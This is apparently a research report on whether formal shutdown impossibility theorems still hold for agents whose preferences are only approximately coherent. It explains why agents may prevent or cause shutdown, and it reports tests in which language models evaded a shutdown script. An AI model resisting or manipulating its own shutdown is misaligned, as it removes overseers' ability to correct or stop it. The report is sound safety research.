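# Do shutdown impossibility theorems still hold for agents that are only approximately coherent?

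## The shutdown theorems and the question of near-coherence

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Since 2015, several authors have proved theorems about it. Most of these theorems show that an agent whose preferences are coherent, in some precise sense, will often interfere with its own button.

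Coherence here mainly means having complete and transitive preferences. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, meaning it ranks that option at least as high. They are transitive if an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z. A theorem can assume both conditions, but nothing in the training of a real system guarantees either, and the resulting preferences will probably meet them only roughly at best. The theorems do not settle what one can conclude about an agent that is only nearly coherent.

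### The problem as Soares and colleagues posed it

Some systems pose no shutdown problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has no means of stopping its operators from turning it off. But most goals are easier to reach for an agent that is still running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that can represent its own off-switch and act on it can therefore have a reason to prevent its shutdown.

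Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the first formal treatment of the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility*. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and they use a shutdown button as a small model of that property. Their agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it assigns a number to every outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. The programmers want a utility function that gives the agent an incentive to shut down when the button is pressed, but no incentive to prevent or cause a press. Any subagents it builds should also obey shutdown commands, and the agent should otherwise maximise a "normal" utility function, the programmers' first attempt at writing down their goals.

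The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that a payoff below a certain threshold gives the agent an incentive to prevent the press, even by an action that wastes some normal utility, and that a payoff above another threshold gives it an incentive to cause one. In an example worked out here from their formulas, the default action leaves a 50% chance of a press and is worth 10 units if no press comes. A manipulative action cuts the chance to 10% but is worth only 9 units if no press comes, because it wastes effort. With a shutdown payoff of 7, the default has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5, and manipulation has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8. The agent therefore manipulates, as it does for every payoff below 7.75. An action that wastes the same effort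 to raise the chance of a press to 90% becomes attractive once the payoff exceeds 10.25.

Between the two thresholds, the agent does not manipulate the button. This band narrows as the agent loses less utility by manipulating, and it shrinks to exactly 10 when the agent loses none. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that if the agent would lose a lot of utility by manipulating, a payoff close to the right value may be enough to prevent it.

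They also examined a more careful design, due to Stuart Armstrong, which adds a correcting term so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, but this design fails in a different way. If the agent receives 10 units of utility when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, its best option under the corrected utility function is to build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. This raises its expected utility from 5 to 10. They left the problem open and suggested that a solution might require abandoning utility maximisation.

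### Thornley's framework

Thornley states his first two theorems in terms of preferences, without a utility function. At each timestep, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions until the agent shuts down, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over trajectories, using the agent's own probabilities. An agent with false beliefs about its shutdown button therefore faces different lotteries from an agent with true beliefs, even in the same situation.

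The framework uses beliefs and preferences to model behaviour, so it requires only that the agent act as if it had them. The framework takes weak preference as basic and defines the other relations from it. The agent (strictly) prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X. If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent. If it weakly prefers neither to the other, it has a *preferential gap* between them, and its preferences are incomplete.

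Indifference and a preferential gap are both ways of lacking a preference. A single choice between X and Y cannot distinguish them, but slightly improving or worsening one of the options can. If an agent is indifferent between two research programmes, any improvement to one, however small, makes the agent prefer it, and any worsening makes the agent prefer the other. If the agent has a preferential gap, it still lacks a preference after at least some of these changes. Much of the later argument depends on this difference.

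The first theorem is set in what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three actions. If it Leaves the button alone, it expects a press with some probability g. Prevent lowers that probability to f, and Cause raises it to h. The actions change only the probability of a press. What happens if the button is pressed, and what happens if it isn't, are the same whichever action the agent takes. Thornley also assumes that an agent never chooses an action if it strictly prefers another available one.

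### Three theorems

The First Theorem shows that an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed to what it expects after a press, and will reliably choose Cause if it has the opposite preference. The proof relies on a condition called Better Chances, under which an agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one. Suppose the chance that the button stays unpressed is 90% with Prevent, 50% with Leave and 10% with Cause. An agent that prefers the unpressed outcome then prefers Prevent. This holds however weak the preference is and however small the shift in probability, so lowering the chance of a press from 50% to 49.9% would have the same effect.

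**The Second Theorem** concerns where such preferences come from. Suppose the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and do not depend on which options are available, and that it lacks a preference between X and Y. If it prefers some option to X, it also prefers that option to Y, and if it prefers X to some option, it also prefers Y to that option. The same holds with X and Y exchanged, so making either one even slightly better or worse gives the agent a preference between them.

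**The Third Theorem** accounts for the time and energy that manipulating a shutdown button usually takes. Here Thornley represents the agent's success at each timestep by a number and writes a trajectory as a list of these numbers ending in "shutdown". An agent is patient in a given case if it will give up some success at an earlier timestep for enough extra success later, and will refuse extra success earlier if it would lose enough later. Wherever an agent is patient, it will give up earlier success either to avoid a later shutdown or to bring one about, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

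The table lists the conditions that each theorem uses.

| Condition | In plain words | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The preference between X and Y does not depend on what else is on offer | yes | yes | yes |
| Transitivity | Weak preferences chain together | yes | yes | yes |
| Completeness | No preferential gaps | no | yes | yes |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and evaluates its present actions accordingly | yes | no | no |
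| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it tried to influence the button | yes | no | no |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally ranked parts of a lottery changes nothing | yes | no | no |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers a higher chance of what it prefers | yes | no | no |
| Pareto Indifference | Equal success at every timestep and equal time of shutdown mean equal rank | no | no | yes |
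| Patience | The agent accepts some delays for a large enough gain | no | no | yes, case by case |

Independence is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change the preference between them. It is not named among the conditions, but it implies Better Chances and, together with Transitivity, the condition about indifference-shifted lotteries.

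The First Theorem does not assume Completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps can satisfy all six of its conditions. If such an agent has a gap between the pressed and the unpressed outcome, it does not prefer one to the other, and the theorem's conclusion that it will interfere does not follow. Because Better Chances works in both directions, the agent then has no preference among Leave, Prevent and Cause. The First Theorem therefore shows how preferences about shutdown lead to actions, but the Second Theorem, which assumes Completeness, is needed to show that a useful agent must have many such preferences.

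The condition on attempted manipulation has drawn the most direct criticism. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof but questions how widely it applies. In Thornley's setting, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad argues that a request is evidence that carrying on could be dangerous, so it should change the agent's beliefs. It also means that some trajectories now involve disobedience, and an agent that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent to that. Thorstad cites tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three capable models of 2025 evaded a shutdown script 88% to 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. The tests give the objection some support, though an instruction was not enough for every model.

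Thornley anticipated part of this. He grants that one could train an agent to dislike manipulating its button, but doubts that anyone could verify that the dislike was general and strong enough to hold when the stakes rise. His worry is about slight violations of the condition, since an agent with a weak aversion to manipulation breaks it but may still manipulate the button.

### The fact-finding agent

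Thornley illustrates the Second Theorem with an agent trained to discover facts. There are six short trajectories, in which it discovers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 facts before shutdown, and six long ones with the same range. Between trajectories of equal length, the agent prefers the one with more facts, as it must to be useful. The other 36 pairs, the *different-length pairs*, each combine a short trajectory with a long one. In how many of them can the agent lack a preference between the two trajectories?

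Suppose the agent lacks a preference between the short and long trajectories with 3 facts each. It prefers the long trajectory with 4 facts to the long one with 3, so by the Second Theorem it also prefers the long one with 4 to the short one with 3. By the same reasoning, it prefers the short one with 3 to the long one with 2. For each short trajectory, there is therefore at most one long trajectory where the agent lacks a preference between the two, so it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. The grid shows an agent that reaches this maximum by ranking trajectories on facts alone. Each cell gives the trajectory the agent prefers.

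| | Long, 0 | Long, 1 | Long, 2 | Long, 3 | Long, 4 | Long, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short, 0** | none | long | long | long | long | long |
| **Short, 1** | short | none | long | long | long | long |
| **Short, 2** | short | short | none | long | long | long |
| **Short, 3** | short | short | short | none | long | long |
| **Short, 4** | short | short | short | short | none | long |
| **Short, 5** | short | short | short | short | short | none |

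Other coherent agents have fewer gaps in their preferences between long and short trajectories. An agent that prefers every long trajectory to every short one has no gaps and always has a reason to prevent shutdown.

The example also shows what the Third Theorem adds. Suppose the agent is patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts at the second timestep to finding 50 at the first. Suppose also that it is indifferent between shutting down after the first timestep and running for one more in which it finds nothing. By Transitivity, it then prefers finding nothing at first and 101 facts afterwards to finding 50 facts and shutting down, so it would give up the 50 facts to keep the button unpressed.

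Thornley concedes that the example is too tidy, since a useful agent need only prefer more facts "by and large", but he argues that the lesson carries over to looser cases. A small calculation made for this report supports him in one such case. Let the agent be indifferent between 2 and 3 facts at either length, and leave everything else unchanged. The agent can now be indifferent between each of the two short trajectories with 2 and 3 facts and each of the two long ones, which allows four blanks where there were two. The maximum rises from 6 to 8 of 36, so at least 28 preferences remain. However, this agent only discriminates less finely between numbers of facts, and it still satisfies Completeness and Transitivity without exception.

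### Agents that almost meet the conditions

Those two conditions apply to all lotteries, so a single exception is enough to violate them. Ten thousand possible trajectories form about 167 billion groups of three. If an agent's preferences are cyclic in just one of those groups, the agent violates Transitivity, and none of the three theorems implies anything about what it will do with its shutdown button. Likewise, a single preferential gap between options the agent never has to choose between violates Completeness, and then the Second and Third Theorems imply nothing about what the agent will do.

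This is not good news for safety, because Thornley says that breaking a condition is necessary but not sufficient for confidence that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone. An agent whose preferences are cyclic over only one triple among billions might behave exactly like a coherent one. Thornley also doubts that violating Transitivity would help keep an agent shutdownable, given that condition's role in his proof.

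Most proposed escapes from the theorems break a condition on a large scale. Thornley's later proposal gives the agent preferences only between same-length trajectories, so all 36 pairs in the fact-finding example would be gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from another exact impossibility. If a robot's utility is the sum of a part for its task and a part for shutdown, no design is both useful and shutdownable unless the preference about shutdown depends on the human's latest instruction. The paper's remedy is to give the instruction absolute priority over the task. Neither proposal shows what happens when an agent departs only slightly from the original conditions.

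Let ε measure how far an agent is from meeting one of a theorem's conditions, with ε = 0 if it meets the condition exactly. Let δ(ε) be the most by which the theorem's conclusion can fail for agents no further away than ε. There are three clear-cut possibilities.

- The conclusion shows *graceful degradation* if it weakens by an amount that shrinks to zero as the violation shrinks to zero, so that δ(ε) approaches 0 with ε.
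- The conclusion *vanishes at once* if arbitrarily small violations are enough to remove it entirely.
- The conclusion *survives intact* if δ(ε) stays at zero for every violation up to some positive size.

*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) gives an example of graceful degradation. It considers agents who violate the Independence-type axiom behind expected utility by a measurable probability ε, and proves that some utility function describing such an agent lies close to a true expected-utility function. The distance between the two goes to zero as ε does. With three possible prizes and utilities from 0 to 1, it is less than 2ε. But these agents' preferences are exactly complete and exactly transitive, the two conditions the Second Theorem depends on most.

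The verdict also depends on whether one measures the agent's incentive or its behaviour, as the model of Soares and colleagues shows. In that model, the agent leaves the button alone when the shutdown payoff is exactly 10. With a 1-unit penalty for manipulation, it still does so for any payoff between 7.75 and 10.25. Without the penalty, an agent with a payoff of 9.99 gains only 0.004 units by cutting the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, and that gain shrinks smoothly to zero as the payoff approaches 10. But a strict maximiser manipulates the button for any gain, however small, so the safe behaviour disappears as soon as the payoff departs from 10. Thornley's First Theorem is about behaviour, since it concludes that an agent that prefers the unpressed outcome reliably chooses Prevent, however slight the preference.

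## Measures of how far preferences are from coherent

Whether a shutdown theorem's conclusion weakens only gradually as agents become less coherent depends on how ε measures distance from coherence. It could reasonably measure the *size* of each departure from a condition, the *frequency* of departures, or the *region* of choices in which they occur. An agent can be close to coherent on one of these measures and far from it on another.

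An example worked out for this report uses the fact-finding agent, which chooses between every pair of five trajectories. The agent discovers 1, 2, 3 and 4 facts respectively in four short trajectories, and none in a long one. It takes the trajectory with more facts in nine of the ten pairs, but it takes the long trajectory over the short one with 4 facts. If its choices reveal its preferences, those preferences are cyclic, because it prefers 4 facts to 3, 3 facts to the long trajectory, and the long trajectory to 4 facts.

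This agent makes only one bad choice in ten, so it is close to coherent by frequency, but by size it is as far from coherent as the ten pairs allow, because no other choice could have lost it 4 facts. The bad choice is also about when to shut down. The six choices between short trajectories contain no mistakes, so an evaluator who tested only same-length pairs would find nothing wrong.

### Indices from consumer economics

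Economists use rationality indices to measure how far shoppers' choices are from coherent. Work on these indices began with a 1973 proposal by Sydney Afriat, according to *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*. The indices start from *revealed preference*. A shopper who buys one basket when another would have cost no more reveals a weak preference for the first, and a strict preference if the other would have cost less. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out cycles of these preferences that contain at least one strict preference. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) complain in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* that a set of purchases either satisfies GARP or doesn't. The axiom alone therefore cannot distinguish a trivial violation from a serious one.

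Suppose a shopper spends $10 on basket A on Monday, when basket B costs $9.50, and $10 on basket B on Tuesday, when basket A costs $5. These purchases violate GARP, and the three main indices give them very different scores.

| Index | Procedure | Score for the two purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's efficiency index | Shrink every budget by the same factor until no cycle remains | 0.95 (best is 1) |
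| Houtman-Maks index | Find the largest subset of choices without a cycle | 1 of 2, or 0.5 (best is 1) |
| Money pump index | Add up the money lost around a cycle and divide by total spending | $5.50 / $20, or 27.5% (best is 0) |

In Afriat's index, buying basket x at prices p counts as evidence of a preference for x over x′ only if e(p·x) ≥ p·x′, where e is an efficiency factor between 0 and 1. The index is the upper limit of the values of e that leave no cycle. Once e falls below 0.95, Monday's purchase stops counting and the cycle disappears. Tuesday's $5 doesn't affect the score, because the index depends only on the first preference in the cycle to drop out as e falls.

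Echenique and colleagues construct an extreme case with three purchases. In each of the first two, the shopper pays exactly what the next basket in the cycle would have cost, so any e below 1 removes both purchases from the evidence. Afriat's index is therefore 1, its best value, even though the shopper violates GARP. In the third, the shopper pays far more than the first basket would have cost. Setting the example's free parameter to 0.1, a value chosen for this report, gives a money pump index of 0.99/1.2, or 82.5%. The index approaches 100% as the parameter shrinks.

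The Houtman-Maks index does not measure how large the violations are. It would still be 0.5 if each alternative basket had been only a cent cheaper. The fact-finding agent scores 0.9 because nine of its ten choices fit a single ranking. Adding 990 choices that fit the same ranking would raise the score to 0.999 without changing what the agent does when shutdown is at stake.

For a cycle of purchases x¹, x², …, the money pump index is Σ pᵏ·(xᵏ − xᵏ⁺¹) / Σ pᵏ·xᵏ, where the last basket is followed by the first. The numerator is what a trader could earn by buying each basket at the prices of the previous purchase in the cycle and selling it to the shopper at the prices the shopper paid. The index is calculated for one cycle at a time, so it does not show how many cycles there are. Averaging over all of them is laborious, since 26 observations per household give about 4.4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles.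 In a comment on the paper that introduced the index, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that computing its mean or median is computationally hard.

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households in a city in the American Midwest. Of these, 396 violated GARP at least once, but the violations were mostly small, with the index centred on about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. They could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained the violations.

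None of the three indices shows where among the choices a violation occurs. Computing an index only on the choices that matter for shutdown does not solve this. In the fact-finding example, the four choices between trajectories of different lengths would earn a perfect score because they contain no cycle on their own. The cycle also needs a choice between two short trajectories. An evaluator must compute the index on all ten choices and then look at which one had to be dropped.

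The two money-based indices also need prices. An experiment on a shutdown button has none, so the experimenter has to choose a substitute, such as facts forgone, and the score depends on that choice. A good score also does not guarantee that preferences are nearly coherent. Chambers and Echenique note that the literature descending from Afriat and from Houtman and Maks does not formally connect choices that almost satisfy a theory with preferences that are near it. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) partly makes this connection for money pumps, by matching two kinds of pump to two kinds of utility maximisation.

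### Incoherent probabilities

The theorems also assume that the agent's degrees of belief, or *credences*, are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Lotteries use the agent's own probabilities, which must sum to 1. An agent that gives a 60% chance to the shutdown button being pressed and a 60% chance to it not being pressed therefore does not face a lottery.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, grade incoherent credences by how much money an agent who bets on them is certain to lose. They treat a credence as the price the agent will pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens. An agent with credences of 0.6 in an event and 0.6 in its opposite pays $1.20 for two tickets, only one of which pays out, and loses $0.20 whatever happens. Doubling the stakes would double the loss without making the credences less coherent, so they divide the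 guaranteed loss by the size of the bets and take the highest ratio that any combination of bets can reach.

The rate depends on how one measures the size of the bets. Dividing by the sum of the two $1 stakes gives 0.1, and dividing by the larger stake gives 0.2. One could also divide by the most that either side could lose on each bet. I calculate that those versions give rates from 0.17 to 0.5 for the same two credences.

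The divisor can even determine whether small violations exist. Suppose the agent pays $1.01 for a certain $1. Its loss divided by the $1 stake is 0.01, which shrinks to zero as the overpayment does. Its loss divided by the most it could lose is 1, because it is certain to lose exactly that much. This second ratio stays at 1 for any overpayment and drops to 0 only when the overpayment disappears. By that measure, this agent cannot be slightly incoherent, so a claim about what happens as ε approaches zero does not apply to it.

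The common scientific practice of always testing at the 5% level is incoherent to a measurable degree. When a statistician tests whether a quantity is 0 rather than 1, using a measurement with a standard deviation of 1, the test is the best one for someone who thought beforehand that 0 had a probability of 0.76. If the standard deviation is 2, that probability is 0.67. The two probabilities should be equal, because the instrument's precision has no bearing on which value is true. Schervish and colleagues calculate that a gambler could exploit the discrepancy at a rate of up to 0.083.

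Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue that moving closer to coherence is worthwhile even for agents who can't be perfectly coherent. They argue that any incoherent set of credences can be moved towards coherence in a way that makes it more accurate, whatever the truth is, and also reduces the guaranteed loss. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* illustrates this with a man whose credences in heads and tails are both 0.2. His guaranteed loss is 0.3 of the total stakes. It falls to 0.2 if he raises both credences to 0.3, and to zero if he raises them to 0.5. Raising them to 0.5 also reduces his squared error from 0.68 to 0.5, whichever way the coin lands.

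Konek objects that losing less to a clever bookmaker does not necessarily mean acting better. Suppose the man knows that the coin lands heads 20% of the time. He can take a gamble that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, or one that pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. With a credence of 0.2 in heads, he takes the second, which is worth 4.6 on average. After moving to 0.5, he takes the first, which is worth 3.8. Konek repairs the argument by scoring credences on how well they guide action. The example also shows that a gradual approach to coherence can change behaviour suddenly, since the man's choice flips when his credence in heads passes one third.

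An agent that starts close to coherent may not stay close. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (Babic, 2022) shows that updating by Bayes' rule can make an incoherent agent less coherent, depending on which data arrive. A measured ε may therefore be out of date once the agent has learned something.

### Why preferential gaps escape these measures

All the choice-based indices treat each choice as expressing a preference. But an agent with incomplete preferences may have no preference between two options and still have to choose one.

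The same preferential gaps can look like a failure of Transitivity or like no failure at all, depending on how the agent settles them. Suppose that in the ten choices, the agent has a preferential gap between the long trajectory and each of the short ones. If it settles each gap by tossing a coin, its four different-length choices have 16 equally likely outcomes. Only five fit a single ranking, with the long trajectory first, last or somewhere between the short ones. The other 11 (69%) contain a cycle, so the agent looks intransitive. The cycle in the original example could have arisen this way. If the agent instead settles every gap by taking the shorter trajectory, its choices fit a complete ranking and it gets a perfect Houtman-Maks score. These figures were calculated for this report.

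Researchers who want agents to have preferential gaps therefore look at repeated choices. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes a training method meant to produce an agent that varies the length of its trajectories at random. The agent plays many short episodes in environments that look identical to it, and the trainers record the length of each trajectory. In later work of this kind, Cullen and colleagues use a score they call Neutrality, which Thorstad describes as the entropy of the trajectory lengths, −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's trajectory has length l. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and an agent that always picks the same length scores 0.

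The neutrality score, which is based on entropy, is only a proxy for a preferential gap. An agent that picks the longer trajectory 60% of the time scores 0.97, but it may have a real preference for longer trajectories that noise partly conceals. The First Theorem requires only a slight preference, and entropy is least sensitive when choices are close to evenly split. An agent with a gap can score 0 if it always takes the first option listed. Indifference between the two lengths can also produce a score of 1, the same as a gap can. Slightly improving one option can still distinguish indifference from a gap, but the result applies only to improvements of the size tried.

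### Attempts at an approximate theorem for AI agents

Searches of preprints, the wider web and the alignment forums up to October 2026 turned up no shutdown impossibility theorem that assumes Completeness or Transitivity only up to a measured error ε and bounds how far the conclusion about the button could fail. Such a theorem may exist in unpublished or obscure work, but the most closely related results relax something else.

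Forum discussion of coherence has mostly been about whether the exact axioms hold. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that money-pump arguments, which try to show that violating an axiom exposes an agent to losing trades, do not establish the axioms. None of the post titles listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page mentions an approximate version, but one of the posts, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, does use a graded notion. It trains classifiers to recognise coherent behaviour in toy reinforcement-learning environments, and the classifiers also give the expected verdicts on new test cases. Anthropic measures a different kind of incoherence in language models, the share of their errors that is unpredictable rather than systematic. None of this work connects its measure to a shutdown button.

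Such a connection would be useful because we should expect a capable agent to only approximate the maximum of its utility function, whatever its designers intended. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that for a large class of utility functions, no agent with realistic computing power can make choices that both maximise the function and obey the rationality axioms. The agent must either approximate the maximum or keep to the axioms and accept results that may be far from optimal.

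*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes an error threshold for the human but no error in the robot's preferences. The robot can act, switch itself off or defer to a human who cannot distinguish two outcomes whose values differ by less than some amount σ. If the robot is certain of the human's values, deferring is the worse option whenever the difference is less than σ.

The closest result is in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025). Nayebi gives an assistant five separate utilities, for deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, and weights them so that the first four outweigh the last. A fully optimal assistant then always waits for the human. For an assistant with errors in its learned utility function and its planning, Nayebi proves that the probability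 of unsafe behaviour in a single step is at most Cε, where ε is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned utility, and C depends on the weights.

With weights of 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1, and the remaining constants set to 1 in size, C equals 1. Errors of 0.002 each then give ε = 0.01, so the chance of unsafe behaviour is at most 1%. The safety guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the errors grow. Nayebi also proves that no single reward signal can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a certain class of environments, but states this impossibility result only for exact maximisers. Even in the ε-version, the assistant always has a utility function, so its preferences are complete and transitive however large the error.

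## Slightly violating Independence: the First Theorem with an error term

Independence is the easiest coherence condition to relax by a measured amount, because an agent can violate it and still have complete and transitive preferences. Such an agent still has a utility function, so we can ask how far that function is from expected utility and how the difference affects the agent's choice among Leave, Prevent and Cause. We have to go through the First Theorem's proof to find where a violation would matter, because the theorem does not list Independence among its conditions.

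### How the proof works

Let U be the lottery the agent expects if the shutdown button stays unpressed, and P the lottery it expects if somebody presses it. The first half of Thornley's proof deals with the fact that the agent's own attempt at manipulation is part of its trajectory, so U and P each have three versions, one for each action. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation makes the agent indifferent between matching trajectories in the three versions. The condition about indifference-shifted lotteries extends this to whole lotteries, so the agent is indifferent among the three versions of P and among the three versions of U. By Transitivity, an agent that prefers U to P under one action prefers U to P under all three.

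By Backward Induction, each action gives the lottery P if the button is pressed and the lottery U otherwise. The probability of a press is f for Prevent, g for Leave and h for Cause. Since f is the smallest, Better Chances implies that an agent that prefers U to P also prefers Prevent to the other two actions, so it reliably chooses Prevent. If it prefers P to U, it reliably chooses Cause by the same reasoning.

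This last step turns a preference about outcomes into a preference about actions, and it needs only Better Chances. The proof doesn't require the agent to value each extra percentage point of probability equally, as an expected-utility maximiser does.

The condition about indifference-shifted lotteries is stronger than it looks. In Thornley's example, it requires an agent that is indifferent between X and Y to be indifferent between 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z. Suppose an agent has complete and transitive preferences that never jump when probabilities change slightly. If it satisfies Better Chances, and this condition for all lotteries, it must be an expected-utility maximiser. This report derives this result by replacing each part of a mixture with an equally ranked gamble between the best and worst trajectories, which makes the mixture's value a probability-weighted average.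 Relaxing Independence for such an agent therefore also requires relaxing this condition. The First Theorem's proof still works, because it only needs to swap single trajectories for equally ranked ones with the same probabilities.

### Rules that distort probabilities

Some decision rules break Independence and still satisfy the main step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk-aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. One response is to let an agent weight probabilities unevenly. If a gamble gives the better of two outcomes with probability p, such an agent values it at w(p) times the value of the better outcome plus (1 − w(p)) times the value of the worse one. The weight w(p) rises from 0 to 1 as p does, but it need not equal p.

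Chambers and Echenique use a version estimated from human choices, w(p) = p^0.74 / [p^0.74 + (1 − p)^0.74]^(1/0.74). It gives a 10% chance a weight of about 0.16 and a 90% chance a weight of about 0.81. Suppose U and P are single trajectories and the agent prefers U. If Prevent raises the chance of no press from 10% to 90%, the agent gains about 65% of the difference in value between U and P, where an expected-utility maximiser would gain 80%. Both agents choose Prevent. Because w always rises with p, they make the same choice for any shift in probability, and the First Theorem's conclusion still holds.

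It can fail once U is itself a gamble. In an example worked out here, the agent weights each outcome by the square of the chance of doing at least that well, minus the square of the chance of doing better, so a chance p of the best outcome gets a weight of p². P is a certain shutdown with 5 facts. U gives 10 facts with a probability of 75% and none otherwise, so the agent values U at 0.75² × 10 = 5.625 and prefers it to P, which is worth 5.

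| Action | Chance of a press | Chance of 10, 5 and 0 facts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 100% | 0%, 100%, 0% | 5.00 |
| Leave | 90% | 7.5%, 90%, 2.5% | 4.78 |
| Prevent | 50% | 37.5%, 50%, 12.5% | 4.53 |

This agent prefers that the button stay unpressed, but it causes a press because it dislikes the extra uncertainty about which outcome it will get. If Prevent could cut the chance of a press to 10%, it would be worth 5.28 and the agent would choose it. Violating Better Chances therefore doesn't make the agent safe and only makes it harder to predict whether the agent will cause a press or prevent one.

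Other rules satisfy Better Chances for every pair of lotteries. The relevant axiom in economics is betweenness, the key assumption of *A simple proof of the representation theorem for betweenness preferences* (2024). Betweenness requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, it ranks any mixture of the two strictly between them. For complete and transitive preferences, this is in effect Better Chances. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) describes two families of rules other than expected utility that satisfy betweenness: disappointment aversion and weighted utility.

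In weighted utility theory, for example, each outcome has a weight as well as a utility, and a lottery's value is the weighted average of its utilities. A mixture of U and P then has a value between theirs, and U's share of the average grows with its probability. So an agent with weighted utility that prefers U to P also prefers Prevent, however unequal the weights are.

An agent cannot combine both kinds of departure and keep the attractive features of each. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) proves a version of this for choices with unknown probabilities. If a rule in the class it studies satisfies betweenness everywhere, and satisfies Independence among options that rank the possible states of the world in the same order, the rule is exactly expected utility.

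### From almost to near

These examples cover only particular rules. Chambers and Echenique give a general bound that covers every agent whose violation of Independence is below a certain size. They assume a finite set of prizes, here trajectories, and complete, transitive and continuous preferences over lotteries. They also assume that there is a best and a worst lottery, each giving a single trajectory for certain, and that among mixtures of these two, the agent prefers those with a higher chance of the best.

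One can then score any lottery by finding a gamble between the best and worst trajectories that the agent ranks equally with it. If the agent is indifferent between a lottery and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best trajectory and a 30% chance of the worst, the lottery's score is 0.7. These scores form a utility function u that runs from 0 to 1 and describes the agent's preferences exactly. An experimenter could measure each score by varying the gamble's odds until the agent is indifferent.

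For an expected-utility maximiser, the score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. The relaxed axiom, *ε-Reduction of compound lotteries*, allows the score to differ from that average by less than ε. If ε is 0.02, a 50–50 mixture of lotteries with scores of 0.7 and 0.3 must have a score between 0.48 and 0.52.

Chambers and Echenique prove that there is then exactly one expected-utility function ℓ that agrees with u on every single trajectory, and that for any other lottery p

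|u(p) − ℓ(p)| < (n − 1)ε,

where n is the number of trajectories that p can produce. The proof builds the lottery up by mixing in one trajectory at a time. Each of the n − 1 mixing steps adds an error smaller than ε. The distance is therefore less than ε for a gamble between two trajectories and less than 9ε for one among ten.

The converse holds with a looser bound. If some expected-utility function lies within ε of u for every lottery and equals u on single trajectories, the agent satisfies the relaxed axiom with an error of 4ε. For example, if such a function is within 0.01 of u everywhere, the reduction error is at most 0.04.

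A second theorem relaxes Independence itself. If an agent is indifferent between p and q, it must also be indifferent between their mixtures with a third lottery once one of the proportions is changed by less than ε. The bound on the distance becomes ε times the square of the number of possible prizes. Chambers and Echenique leave open whether this version has a converse.

They motivate the approach with a variant of the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern of choices that no expected-utility function can describe:

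- Lottery A pays $4,000 with a probability of 80%, and lottery B pays $3,000 for certain.
- Lottery C pays $4,000 with a probability of 20%, and lottery D pays $3,000 with a probability of 25%.

C is a one-in-four chance of playing A, and D is a one-in-four chance of playing B, so Independence requires anyone who prefers B to A to prefer D to C. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people these choices, with the amounts in Israeli currency, 82% preferred B to A, but 83% preferred C to D.

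The weighting function above reproduces the pattern if the agent values x dollars at x^0.54. Then A is worth 61.7 and B 75.4, while C is worth 22.1 and D 22.0. Raising the chance of winning in D from 25% to 27% lifts its value to 23.1, which removes the conflict. Chambers and Echenique describe this as an adjustment of ε = 0.02 and note that it reconciles only these four choices.

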